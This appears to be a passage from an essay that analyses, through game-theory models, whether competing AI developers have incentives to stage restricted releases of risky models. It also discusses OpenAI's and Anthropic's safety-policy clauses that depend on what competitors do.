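With more than two developers, each has to trust more rivals to stage. Suppose a developer has three rivals, and any one of them could take its customers by releasing at once. If the rivals decide independently, the developer must be about 86% sure that each will stage to be 62.5% sure that all three will. An immediate release by one rival would also end much of the head start that staging gives defenders, so the developer's incident loss might be well above 75 if it stages alone.

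*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a different model to study the effect of the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

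Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, so se/µ = 1/n, or

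s = µ/(en),

with s never going above 1. If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, they both choose complete safety.

Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the risk rises from 50% to about 67% if the teams know their own capabilities, whether or not they also know each other's. This complicates staged rollout, because developers usually publish a restricted model's test results on the first day, showing rivals how far behind they are. Askell and colleagues, by contrast, favour openness, because companies can earn trust by showing that they cooperate. The two positions are compatible if developers disclose more about their precautions than about their models' abilities, though it is hard to justify restricting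 a model without explaining what it can do.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with an enormous prize. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may instead be a race with no finish line, and that companies sometimes do better by arriving second and learning from the leader. Their description fits the releases of 2026 better, since a developer that launched two weeks late could still sell its model and compete with the next one. The single-race assumption would be more relevant if one company were close to a breakthrough that could put it permanently ahead.

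### Unequal models and repeated releases

The two-developer game also assumes that the models are equally good. A developer with a much better model loses fewer customers by staging alone. If it lost 100 in sales instead of 150, its total loss would be 175. That is less than the 200 it loses when both release, so it would stage whatever its rival did. This fits Mythos Preview, which was months ahead of the trend in hacking ability when Anthropic restricted it.

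Staging prevents few incidents when a model adds little to what attackers already have. If staging saved only 50 in incident losses instead of 125, releasing at once would be better in every case. OpenAI and Google may have reasoned this way when they released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon to paying customers on the first day.

Developers also face the same choice with each new model, which generally makes cooperation easier. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that skips staging while its rival stages gains 47.5 once. If the rival responds by never staging again, the developer then loses 12.5 on every later release compared with mutual staging. After four such releases, its losses exceed its gain, provided it cares as much about later losses as about the first gain. Askell and colleagues warn that very fast progress could make the race more like a single round, since a developer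 that expects to be far ahead soon has little reason to worry about retaliation.

They also describe the assumption that companies care only about profit as a kind of worst case. Employees and executives may want to avoid harm even when doing so is unprofitable, and assuming they care only about money could help make it true.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both include clauses about competitors' conduct. Neither policy requires limited previews, but the clauses show how each company might respond if a competitor took less care.

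When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

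Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with commitments about competitors. In the July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they read as follows:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
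| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed until it can |
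| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. That standard is high, so the promises to delay probably didn't cover any model released in 2026. They also don't cover the most worrying case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

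Anthropic can still hold a model back when none of these promises applies, as it clarified on 2 April, five days before it announced Mythos Preview.

Anthropic defends the change by describing a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author had pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the author accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

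Critics think the change is much bigger than that. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and pointed out that Anthropic could have included the condition from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appreciated the honesty but thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable.

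In the original game, an unconditional promise to stage works. If a developer is certain that its rival will stage, it stages too, because it loses 125 by staging and 140 otherwise. In the version where developers bear half the damage, the rival takes advantage of the promise and loses 40, while the developer that made it loses 187.5.

Anthropic's defence is therefore good if real incentives resemble the second game. I think they do for catastrophic risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. The argument is much weaker for a short preview of a model that is good at hacking, where a developer seems to lose fairly little by acting alone.

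A conditional promise also requires a company to know what its rivals are doing. OpenAI gave its September training pause as an example of a safety choice it had to make without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company argued for common standards by pointing to the pause's competitive disadvantage. Altman had also discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, Siddiqui reports, though they might struggle to agree on one.

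Staging is easier to check than a pause in training. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the company's next training run or will see when it starts. But anyone can find out whether a model is on sale. A developer could promise to hold a preview for every large advance in hacking ability as long as its main rivals did the same, and customers would quickly notice if one of them stopped. To avoid breaking antitrust law, each company would have to make that promise independently, and none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has publicly done so.
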